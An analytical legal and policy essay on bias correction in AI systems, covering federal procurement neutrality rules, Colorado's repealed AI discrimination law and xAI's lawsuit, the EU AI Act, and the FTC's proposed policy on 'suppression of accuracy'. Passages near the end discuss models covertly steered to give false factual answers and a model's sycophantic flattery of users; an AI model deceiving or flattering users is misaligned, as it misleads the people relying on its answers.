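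The argument from a buyer's freedom is strong, but it does not show that neutrality is free of preferences, because buyers are allowed to have preferences. The argument about public servants supports accuracy and disclosure more directly than it supports a list of suspect concepts.

### Objections and replies

Contractors mostly objected that nobody could tell what would satisfy the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) called "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and untestable, and complained that a company that configured everything correctly could be liable for the behavior of a model someone else trained. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a trade group for small developers, argued that the June draft would put virtually all language models in violation, because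 every developer selects training data intentionally.

ACT overstates its case, because the draft banned data selection only when it was used to embed partisan judgments. Removing spam, for example, is not partisan. Cases are harder to classify when a developer excludes a website as unreliable and most of the site's readers belong to one party. That decision could be quality control or politics, and a contractor building on another company's model usually can't find out which.

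ACT accepted the government's reason for keeping its tests secret, which is that a vendor who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. But it warned that the standard could change with each administration, and asked for a general description of the tests that would stay fixed once the contract was signed. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing for bias is hard to criticize, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Giving vendors notice and time to fix a problem reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the official who sends the notice also interprets the words.

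Another worry is that the rule will change the models everyone else uses. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the move the order's "biggest error" and suggested to FedScoop that it could have ripple effects. That depends largely on whether vendors correct their models through system prompts or retraining. A vendor can give federal customers their own system prompt at little cost and leave its public product alone, and Vought's memorandum mentions such customizable instructions. Retraining is expensive, so a vendor that retrained a model to satisfy an agency would probably sell the same model to the public. In its final clause, GSA asks for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model, which allows either approach.

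## Duties to correct bias in Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have required private companies to guard against discrimination by their AI systems, whoever the customer was. Vendors could not have avoided this duty by selling to someone else, as they can with the federal government's terms. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. Both argued that a law presented as removing bias would make companies add it. The legislature replaced the law a month later, before it had taken effect, and no court has ruled on the argument.

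### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 required developers and deployers of AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". Developers build the systems, and deployers use them to make decisions about people. In the loan example, a software company might be the developer and the bank the deployer. The duty applied when a system was a substantial factor in a decision about someone's education, job, loan, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

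The law defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI by a company that led to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disadvantaged people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The definition therefore covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It exempted systems that a company offered or used solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

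Developers also had to document the risks for deployers, publish a summary of how they managed those risks, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination. Deployers had to write risk-management policies and impact assessments. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The law required reasonable care, a standard borrowed from negligence law. It did not require companies to equalize results between groups, and a developer that took sensible precautions could comply even if some discrimination still occurred. But the law did not specify which precautions were sensible.

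Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act "with reservations". He wrote that antidiscrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent". His description leaves out disparate impact, which has been part of employment law since *Griggs*. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced the act, called it "really problematic". The legislature postponed its effective date from February to June 2026 without changing its contents.

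### xAI's six claims

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, makes six constitutional claims. Two rely on the First Amendment's protection of speech, two on limits to a state's power over interstate commerce, one on the rule against vague laws, and one on equal protection.

The commerce claims depend least on whether a correction removes bias or adds it. The law covered decisions about Colorado residents wherever those decisions were made. xAI gives the example of a Coloradan who visits a health care company's office in another state, where staff use Grok, xAI's language model, to make a medical decision. xAI argues that Colorado may not regulate such a transaction at all, and that the cost of changing Grok nationwide would far exceed any local benefit. A judge could accept either claim without deciding what counts as bias. xAI discusses corrections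 directly only once in these claims, when it warns that developers might "incidentally overcorrect" and cause the discrimination the law was meant to prevent.

xAI argues that the law is vague, asking how far back "historical discrimination" goes, whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century, and which traits count toward "diversity". These are fair questions, but they are hard to reconcile with xAI's charge that the law imposes a "State-enforced orthodoxy", because a company that cannot tell what a law favors will have trouble showing that the law favors a particular ideology. xAI avoids this difficulty in its other objection to the vague terms, which is that they would let the attorney general enforce the law arbitrarily against political opponents.

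xAI challenges the disclosure duties in one of its speech claims. Courts review some compelled disclosures leniently if they are factual and uncontroversial, such as calorie counts. But xAI argues that a developer could not describe its risks of "algorithmic discrimination" without adopting Colorado's contested definition of the term. It adds that many AI companies already publish bias evaluations, and that Colorado could test the models itself.

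xAI has made a related challenge in California, where a state law requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025), a page of coverage on that case, records that a federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it would expose trade secrets. xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amicus Brief* supports lenient review for laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products. The California case is only a rough guide to Colorado's law, since a company can describe its data without taking a position on what discrimination is.

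### The Justice Department's argument

The United States joined the case on April 24, using a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it intervene in equal protection cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a running record of the lawsuit, reproduces the central passage of the Department's complaint. Its argument has four steps:

1. Deployers must monitor their systems' results and act on any risk of unlawful discrimination, before a court has found any.
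2. Every system produces some disparities between groups.
3. Deployers that fear liability will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear.
4. Adjusting a system to balance demographic groups is itself discrimination, and a state may not pressure companies into it.

The third step is a prediction about how companies would behave, which nobody could check because the law never took effect. The Constitution becomes relevant at the fourth step, because the Equal Protection Clause binds a state that makes companies recalibrate their models.

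If a court accepted this argument, it would be hard to limit the argument to Colorado. Title VII also makes employers liable for some disparities, which gives them a reason to watch their results by race. Justice Scalia raised that conflict in a separate opinion in *Ricci*, and the Supreme Court has not resolved it.

Paragraph 51 of the Department's complaint illustrates the fourth step with a screening tool that disadvantages white applicants. In the Department's view, the deployer discriminates against applicants of other races when it recalibrates the tool to help white applicants. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer has 90 interviews to offer and 100 white and 100 Black applicants. Its tool picks 36 white applicants and 54 Black applicants. After recalibration it picks 45 from each group, so nine Black applicants lose an interview.

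Whether those nine Black candidates suffered discrimination depends on what the employer changed. For example, the tool might have been unable to read transcripts from a university that many of the white candidates had attended, and treated their degrees as missing. Few people would call it discrimination if the employer fixed that error and the nine lost interviews they would have received only because the tool had overlooked better-qualified people.

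If instead the tool read every transcript correctly and the employer added points to white candidates' scores until the totals matched, the nine lost their interviews because of race, which Title VII would ordinarily forbid. The Department's conclusion fits this employer but not the one that fixed how the tool read transcripts. If every recalibration that moved interviews between racial groups were discrimination, an employer could not lawfully fix a fault that harmed white applicants.

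The example also weakens the charge that Colorado was imposing an ideology about race, because it depends on the law protecting white applicants too. The definition lists race as a protected trait without singling out any race, so the basic duty passes the reversal test from the hiring cases. If the law favored anyone, it did so through the exemption for diversity.

### What the word "unlawful" does

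Colorado could answer much of the Department's argument by pointing to the word "unlawful" in its definition. On the ordinary reading, a disparity meets that definition only if another law already forbids it. A deployer whose hiring test survived the *Griggs* procedure would have had nothing to correct, however large the racial gap. A deployer that added points by race to comply would have committed unlawful differential treatment, which it was supposed to guard against.

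xAI often argues as though the word were absent. It warns of enforcement "for any disparate impact" and says the law targets "raw statistical imbalances". Someone might defend this by reading "unlawful" as describing only "differential treatment", so that any differential impact would count. But xAI itself, in its free speech argument, shortens the definition to "an unlawful differential … impact", which accepts that the word applies to both.

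In a better reply, the Justice Department keeps the word "unlawful" but objects that deployers must act "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". A company cannot be sure that a disparity is lawful until a court says so, and proving that a test is job-related is expensive. New Haven paid $100,000 for its promotion exams. An engineer can move a model's cutoff in minutes, so a cautious company might remove a gap it was entitled to keep.

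That risk is real, but an employer that moves a cutoff by race can also expect a suit from the applicants who lose out. Employers have faced both risks for decades. Colorado mainly added a duty to look for problems in advance and extended that duty to developers, who usually do not hire or lend to the people their models score.

In some areas, the word "unlawful" in Colorado's statute gives little guidance. The statute's list of traits includes reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. A company would have had to find out, for each trait and each of the eight kinds of decision the statute covers, whether another law made an unequal effect unlawful.

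### The exemption for a wider pool

The word "unlawful" does not resolve xAI's challenge to the diversity exemption, which xAI reads as a "safe harbor" for racial preferences. xAI says it could either keep Grok truth-seeking and risk penalties, or rebuild it to increase diversity and be exempt. It argues that the exemption violates equal protection because *Croson* and *SFFA* require a state to identify specific past discrimination before favoring racial groups, and Colorado's legislature had made no findings.

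The text supports a narrower reading. Expanding an applicant pool ordinarily means getting more people to apply, as the employer in *Duffy v. Wolle* did when it advertised a post nationally. An employer that does this still chooses among the applicants by the same standard. The words "customer pool" are harder to read this way. A lender's customers are the people it has already approved, so a lender could claim that approving more borrowers from one group expands the pool. If the exemption covered that, it would protect a preference for that group, and *Croson* would be a serious obstacle.

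The exemption was less useful than xAI suggests. It covered only this statute, not Title VII or fair lending law, and it applied only if the system's sole purpose was diversity or redress. xAI describes Grok as a general-purpose product that drafts emails, analyzes business data and summarizes medical literature. Grok was therefore very unlikely to qualify, so xAI did not really face the choice it describes.

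Another exemption, which xAI leaves out when quoting the statute, covered companies' own testing to identify, mitigate or prevent discrimination, regardless of which group the testing helped. If the legislature had exempted only this testing and ordinary outreach, xAI's equal protection claim would be much weaker.

### Truth-seeking and editorial judgment

xAI's main speech claim requires a court to see the training of a language model as expression. xAI therefore stresses how much of the developer's own judgment goes into it. Writing example answers for a model is "an intensely editorial undertaking", and developers make value judgments at every later stage too, including the system prompt. xAI's illustration is a basketball fan in Oklahoma City who trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best player in place of Denver's Nikola Jokić. Grok, in this part of the complaint, reflects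 xAI's "hierarchy of values and its viewpoint-driven philosophy".

In the opening pages, xAI instead says that it designed Grok to answer "to only evidence and reason", and that Colorado would make the company give up its "disinterested pursuit of truth". This frames xAI's own work as removing distortion and the state's as adding it. It treats the current Grok as the undistorted baseline, although xAI says in the later pages that any model carries its developer's values.

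Legally, this need not hurt xAI. A newspaper that tries only to report the facts still makes editorial choices, and the First Amendment protects them. A developer that values truth above everything else can likewise claim protection for that value. xAI does not have to prove that Grok is accurate, because the government generally may not rewrite a speaker's views, even mistaken ones.

The tension matters more for the claim that Colorado would distort the truth. If training always involves value judgments, a change Colorado required might replace one judgment with another, and someone would have to show which version was more accurate. xAI expects the law to suppress "statistically accurate explanations". A developer could do that by hiding a true pattern to avoid a disparity, but not by fixing a résumé screener that could not read some applicants' transcripts.

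xAI also offers examples of bias in its competitors' models, among them the Gemini pictures and DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan. The oddest comes from a blogger who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Only Grok answered "Drive". xAI infers that the others have "some form of eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that they overlooked the need to bring the car. With DeepSeek there were published Chinese rules to point to, but here xAI presents what looks like a reasoning mistake as an added ideology, with no evidence that anyone added it.

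### *Moody v. NetChoice* and the difference a state order makes

xAI relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for its view that training is speech. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label users' posts. Texas defended its law as a correction, saying that the platforms were biased against conservatives and that it wanted to restore balance. Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court's majority that a platform expresses itself when it compiles and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules, and that a state may not interfere to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

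In *Moody*, the state described its order as the removal of bias, but this did not help its case. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private speakers. If xAI decides to make Grok more cautious about race, it is choosing its own message, and users who dislike the result can switch to another model. If Colorado orders the same change, it overrides every developer's choice, and users who preferred the old answers may have no alternative. Even if the resulting models were identical, a court would treat Colorado's order as a First Amendment problem and xAI's decision as the exercise of a right.

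Equal protection law makes the same distinction, applying strict scrutiny when a state orders a racial correction but not when a company chooses to make one.

xAI still has much to prove after *Moody*. The Court sent both cases back without a final ruling on either law because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the answer might differ if a platform handed its moderation decisions to an AI. A language model's answers are even further from a person's own message than a moderated feed is, because nobody at the company has chosen or even seen them.

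Colorado could also reply that its law regulated decisions and affected speech only incidentally. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring will require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, but that this does not make the ban a regulation of speech. A number that ranks a job applicant looks more like part of a hiring decision than an editorial. The reply is weaker for a general chatbot. xAI points out that the law applied to "any content" used as a basis for a covered decision, which could include interview questions or a summary of a writing sample.

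A judge could therefore reach different answers for different uses of Grok. The same reasoning would apply to the federal government if it tried to require neutrality from all models, not just the ones it buys, because neutrality is also a view of what counts as balanced.

### The stay and the replacement law

On April 27, 2026, almost as soon as the Justice Department had joined the lawsuit, a magistrate judge paused it on the parties' joint motion. The order, which the Clearinghouse reproduces, bars the attorney general from starting any investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The judge cited the cost of litigation and the parties' agreement, and did not assess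 whether the law was constitutional.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes a proposal that Polis was then promoting. It would have made developers liable for discriminatory results when deployers used their tools as designed, and deployers liable when they modified the tools or used them in unintended ways.

On May 14 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals and reenacts the earlier law's provisions. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* lists the requirements the legislature removed, which include the duty of reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programs. Companies in Colorado remain subject to older antidiscrimination statutes. The Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document*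 (2026) calls the old law the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act" and the new one the "Automated Decision-Making Technology Act".

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. As *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains, a deployer will have to tell people that it uses automated technology to influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain in plain language what role the technology played. That person may then ask to correct inaccurate personal data that the deployer relied on, but may not demand that the deployer correct opinions, predictions or scores.

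This is a large change for a rejected applicant at the hypothetical bank. If the bank's records show an income of $30,000 instead of the true $50,000, the applicant can have the error fixed. If every record is accurate but the model reflects an unequal history, the applicant has nothing to correct under the new law. Colorado kept the correction of factual errors, which almost everyone accepts as a removal because a false income figure is wrong on any baseline. It dropped corrections that require a view about what lending should look like.

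*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation of AI, notes that the repeal may make some or all of the claims in xAI's lawsuit moot. The equal protection claims seem most likely to be moot, because they challenge a definition and an exemption that governed a duty that no longer exists. xAI may file an amended complaint, and it could adapt its objections to compelled disclosure, vague terms and Colorado's reach beyond its borders for use against the new law.

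As far as the public record shows, the rules that will start xAI's 28 days are not final. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page dates the first draft August 11 and the hearing October 26. The attorney general issued a revised draft on October 6. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which Crenshaw (2026) filed for the US Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general promised in the cover letter to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber replied that such a promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Technology and banking groups also complained about the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

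If the state adopted final rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to file. Companies would then owe the new duties from January 1, while the April order still barred the attorney general from enforcing them. The docket, last updated on November 16, showed no injunction motion and no ruling on the merits. Federal officials continued to cite the repealed law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal published that summer still named it.

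### Bias correction under the EU AI Act

The European Union has kept a duty much like the one Colorado repealed. Article 10 of its AI Act applies to providers (the Act's term for developers) of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. Providers must examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Like the word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition, the reference to prohibited discrimination limits the discrimination covered to what the law already forbids.

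A provider often cannot find a bias without knowing people's ethnicity, religion or health. EU data protection law ordinarily forbids companies to process such "special categories" of personal data, so the original AI Act created an exception in Article 10(5). A provider could use the data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if it met these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
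- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorized people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- The provider does not pass the data to anyone else.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

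The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to AI systems and models outside the high-risk category, subject to the same kind of safeguards. The final text keeps the wording "strictly necessary", which the European Commission had proposed to relax to "necessary". The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

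The exception allows a provider to know someone's ethnicity but does not settle how it may use that knowledge. Suppose a provider learns that its credit model underrates applicants of Turkish origin because it misreads foreign employment records. The provider may use ethnic data to find the fault and check the repair, but it would need a justification in equality law to set a lower cutoff for those applicants. American disputes over corrections often conflate knowing an applicant's race with acting on it, so collecting racial data itself comes under suspicion.

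European equality law helps explain why the removal framing meets less resistance. EU directives define indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, as discrimination even without proof of intent. They also let member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race. A European company that corrects a disparity is therefore applying a settled legal principle, while an American company has to worry about a Supreme Court skeptical of race-conscious remedies.

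Accuracy is also a weaker defense in Europe. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices where reliable statistics showed different risks. The ruling is close to anticlassification, since it stopped insurers from using sex to set prices. But it also means that a European developer cannot defend an unequal result simply by saying that the data are accurate.

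European law still limits preferences for underrepresented groups. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men in departments where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for individual men. A provider that adjusted a hiring model until its results were equal across groups could face an argument much like the one in *Kalanke*.

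Because the AI Act treats bias correction as an exception to a privacy rule, the main objections have come from those who worry about sensitive data, such as the data protection authorities that opposed the proposal to weaken "strictly necessary". Developers in Europe also have no close equivalent of the First Amendment claim that xAI brought, since European courts usually weigh free expression against other rights. Opposition may also be limited partly because the duty to correct bias has not yet begun to apply, and no rejected applicant has had the chance to challenge a correction made under it.

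## The Federal Trade Commission's proposal on suppressed accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2-0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The statement would treat some bias corrections as a kind of false advertising. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Unlike the federal purchasing rule, the policy would apply to companies selling AI to anyone. The vote came seven weeks after Colorado repealed its duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination.

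President Trump had asked for the statement in Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its statute overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC was almost four months late. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the order used Colorado's original law as its example of a rule that could "force AI models to produce false results". The order therefore assumed that a model's answers are true until a state interferes with them.

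In the FTC's announcement (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Reuters described the same conduct that day as training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses, and reported that companies might break the law by doing so (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*).

### The deception argument

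Since the 1980s, the FTC has called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that would affect the consumer's choices. It applies this test to AI in four steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources.
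2. Users therefore expect accurate answers that serve the purpose they asked for.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward another aim misleads those users.
4. The difference is material, because people rely on the answers when they make decisions.

The FTC supports the first step with quotations from advertising. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that these include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The most detailed critique of this step is *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), by the director of the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021. Sayyed argues that much of this language is puffery, the vague boasting that the FTC's own policy assumes consumers do not take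 seriously. "Like an expert in your pocket" is a good example. "Accurate" is harder to dismiss, but a company that calls its product accurate has not promised to pursue only accuracy. If the FTC thinks consumers hear such a promise, Sayyed argues, it needs surveys or similar evidence about each company's claims.

The FTC's evidence for the second step is a finding from Anthropic's research, which it took from a *Forbes* column, that more than 90% of the time users accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they think the developer trained the model to do. Sayyed points out that they may expect a balance of accuracy, safety, legality and tone. The FTC itself accepts that AI systems pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this.

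The third step does not depend on the company's motive. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists several motives the FTC has in mind, including obeying a state law, responding to public pressure and promoting the developer's own policy views. Sayyed agrees that, under settled law, motive is irrelevant to deception.

On the fourth step, the FTC's existing policy presumes that express claims and claims about central features, such as performance or safety, are material. It calls for "special caution" with other implied claims. Sayyed thinks the FTC should have to prove materiality here, especially if the steering affects only some answers on contested topics. Someone who uses a chatbot to repair spreadsheets might not care how it describes the history of immigration.

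### Accidental errors and deliberate changes

The FTC's best-known example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions, in order to correct "what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". Sayyed traces this example to a single Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks, and says an agency that demands evidence from advertisers should have better evidence itself. Fentonmiller (2026) complains in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* that the FTC has not identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer.

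The FTC does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce without anyone intending them. It attributes these to the limits of technology rather than to a decision to prioritize another aim over accuracy. A company could still deceive people by understating how often its model hallucinates.

Sayyed calls this a sensible limit, but it may not last. In a joint comment with 20 other attorneys general, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) warns that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, and that failing to do so would then be a design choice. For example, a developer would be deliberately putting popularity ahead of accuracy if it could halve its model's false answers by training it to admit uncertainty, but didn't because customers prefer a confident tone.

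The distinction also has an odd effect on bias. A résumé tool trained on prejudiced supervisors' ratings may underrate good applicants even though nobody designed it to. On the FTC's account, that error looks like a hallucination, which isn't a problem by itself. But a vendor who notices the error and retrains the tool has made a deliberate change, and so has to worry about "steering".

The FTC also exempts some deliberate changes. Sayyed's comment cites a footnote that excludes limits for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. The examples of wrongful steering include "equity", avoiding disparate impact and "left-wing ideology". But a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for. Sayyed argues that the FTC should require disclosure in both situations or neither, unless it can show that consumers expect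 one and not the other. The FTC may well be able to show this for some refusals, since few people would be surprised that a chatbot won't help them break into a computer network.

### What a company would have to disclose

According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could keep its correction if it clearly told users that it was putting other objectives ahead of the ones they requested or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that later advertising contradicted probably would not be either. The further the system departed from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be.

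Arnold & Porter is unsure whether it would be enough for a vendor to say that its system's outputs are designed to comply with the law, including antidiscrimination law. The difficulty is partly about framing. A vendor that fixed a fault in its résumé tool would want to say "we removed an error that underrated some applicants". If the FTC insisted on a notice that the vendor prioritizes another objective over accuracy, the vendor would have to describe the repair as adding an objective, which it would consider false.

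Sayyed thinks such a demand would raise a constitutional problem, because the government can more easily compel factual disclosures than statements on contested matters. xAI made much the same objection to Colorado's original law. Requiring developers to state in their own words what they changed and why would avoid most of this problem.

### The claim about state laws

The FTC concedes that its statute does not expressly override state law, but argues that it does so by implication where a state requires conduct that deceives consumers. Colorado is again the main example, though the argument was stronger before the state dropped the duty of care. In a footnote, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" its law but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". Arnold & Porter explains that developers might still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use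 their products.

The FTC's own disclosure option weakens the claim further. If a state law led a company to change its model, the company could satisfy both governments by making the change and telling its users. Steptoe and Sayyed both describe this route. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might answer that courts sometimes override a state law because it obstructs a federal purpose, even when companies can obey both, and that the changes states encourage may be hard to disclose fully. But a state law that leaves companies free to disclose whatever they like does little to obstruct that purpose.

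The attorneys general add that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law displaces state law, so the FTC cannot make that decision in a policy statement.

### The attorneys general's reply

The 21 attorneys general represent 20 states, including Colorado, and the District of Columbia. They agree with the FTC that companies should answer for what they say about their products and that consumers value accuracy. They reject the idea that a model is neutral until someone adjusts it, since developers shape it at every stage and the training data are already biased.

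The attorneys general argue that a correction can make a model more accurate. They cite a genetic tool that predicts disease less well for nonwhite patients because its developers had too little data about them. Adding the missing data would reduce the bias and improve the predictions. The National Consumer Law Center takes a similar position in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, which accuses the FTC of claiming that removing biases deceives consumers. That overstates the FTC's claim, which concerns changes that companies hide.

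The FTC and the attorneys general both use a removal framing, but they want companies to do opposite things. Suppose a developer retrains a résumé model so that Group B's scores go up. The FTC would suspect that the retraining had distorted an accurate model and that undoing or disclosing it would restore honesty, while the attorneys general would suspect that the original scores were distorted and that the retraining repaired them. As with the invented hiring test, only data on job performance would show which suspicion is correct.

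The attorneys general also go too far when they write that changes made to comply with the law do not reduce accuracy at all. Antidiscrimination law sometimes does reduce accuracy, as it presumably did for European insurers once *Test-Achats* stopped them from pricing by sex. Their claim is usually fair for American employment law, because the *Griggs* procedure never requires an employer to replace a good test with a worse one.

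Elsewhere in their comment, the attorneys general offer a justification that withstands this objection. They describe each legal obligation as a value judgment that a legislature made democratically, and a legislature may decide that equal treatment is worth some loss of accuracy. But this justification is an addition framing, which fits poorly with the claim that nothing is lost.

### The argument applied to a hiring tool

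Suppose a vendor advertises a résumé-scoring tool by promising that higher-scoring applicants will do the job better. As with the invented hiring test, the tool either underrates Group B by 5 points at every score or is equally accurate for both groups. In both cases, the vendor raises Group B's scores by 5 points without disclosing it.

The vendor's promise is specific enough to test, so the vendor cannot dismiss it as puffery. The employer expects good predictions, and probably also a tool that will not get it sued for discrimination. If the original tool was faulty, the added points improve the predictions, so the change has not misled the employer about accuracy. A vendor that knew of the fault, left it alone and kept advertising accurate scores would have a worse problem. In a similar case, the FTC accused IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, of claiming without enough evidence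 that its software was free of racial bias.

The FTC's argument works if the original tool was accurate. In that case, after the change, a Group B applicant with a score of 72 will perform like a Group A applicant with a score of 67. The employer is paying for predictions and does not know that the scores no longer predict performance accurately.

The change would probably be material even if it improved the scores. Rejected applicants would sue the employer first, so the employer would want to know that its vendor had adjusted scores by group. With the faulty tool, though, the vendor concealed its method rather than a loss of accuracy. The FTC could pursue that concealment without calling the correction ideological.

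Arnold & Porter reads the FTC as wanting disclosures to reach both a company's customers and the people on whom it uses an AI system. But the applicants are harder to fit into the argument because they did not buy the hiring tool and may never have seen its marketing, in which case the marketing could not have shaped their expectations.

### The argument applied to a factual question

Suppose a student asks a chatbot who discovered the structure of DNA, and it answers "James Watson and Francis Crick". A developer who believes that histories of science have neglected women could train the model to answer instead that Rosalind Franklin made the discovery alone. That answer is false, and every step of the FTC's argument applies to it. The developer advertised accuracy, the student expected it, the answer misled the student, and the error mattered because the student put it in an essay.

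The developer could instead train the model to add that Watson and Crick relied on Franklin's X-ray data. The motive and secrecy would be the same, but the answer would be true and more complete than the original, and it would not give the student a false belief. Since the FTC holds that a good motive does not excuse a misleading answer, it should not call a true answer misleading because it dislikes the motive.

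The FTC's phrase "in the facts", read literally, covers only the first kind of training, which few people would defend. The FTC's other examples are broader. For instance, a model can avoid disparate impact without stating anything false.

Some questions have no accurate answer to compare a reply with. If the student asks whether Franklin's colleagues treated her fairly, a good reply will include both facts and a judgment. Sayyed argues that the FTC cannot determine the "best output" for such a request. The same applies to advice about a marriage, even though the FTC cites personal advice as evidence of how much people trust these systems.

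### Free speech, vagueness and authority

In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine the same policy for newspapers. Newspapers say they report the truth, and readers believe them. If a federal agency could therefore order any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer, nearly everyone would consider that censorship.

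The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expects, that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. This reply is strong when a company has made a specific promise. For example, a newspaper that advertised "we never take money for stories" and then took money would have little basis for objecting to a fraud case. The reply is weaker when the FTC infers the promise from general marketing and must read the product's answers to decide whether the company broke it.

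The three groups also object that the FTC has singled out one side of a political debate, and warn that a future commission could use the same power against models' answers about climate science or vaccines. They quote the Supreme Court's remark in *Moody v. NetChoice* that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. The FTC itself criticizes states for trying to change models' outputs. The Cato Institute accepts that criticism but asks the FTC to restrain its own use of Section 5 as well. Both free-market groups and civil liberties organizations such as the ACLU (2026) opposed the proposal on speech grounds.

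Vagueness makes the speech problem worse, because companies that cannot tell what is forbidden tend to avoid anything close to it. In another footnote, the FTC admits that the exact line "may be difficult to draw". The law firm ZwillGen, in its critique *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), gives the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering its users. A developer that trains this habit out makes the model more accurate, but may also steer it away from what some users want, such as praise for a bad business plan.

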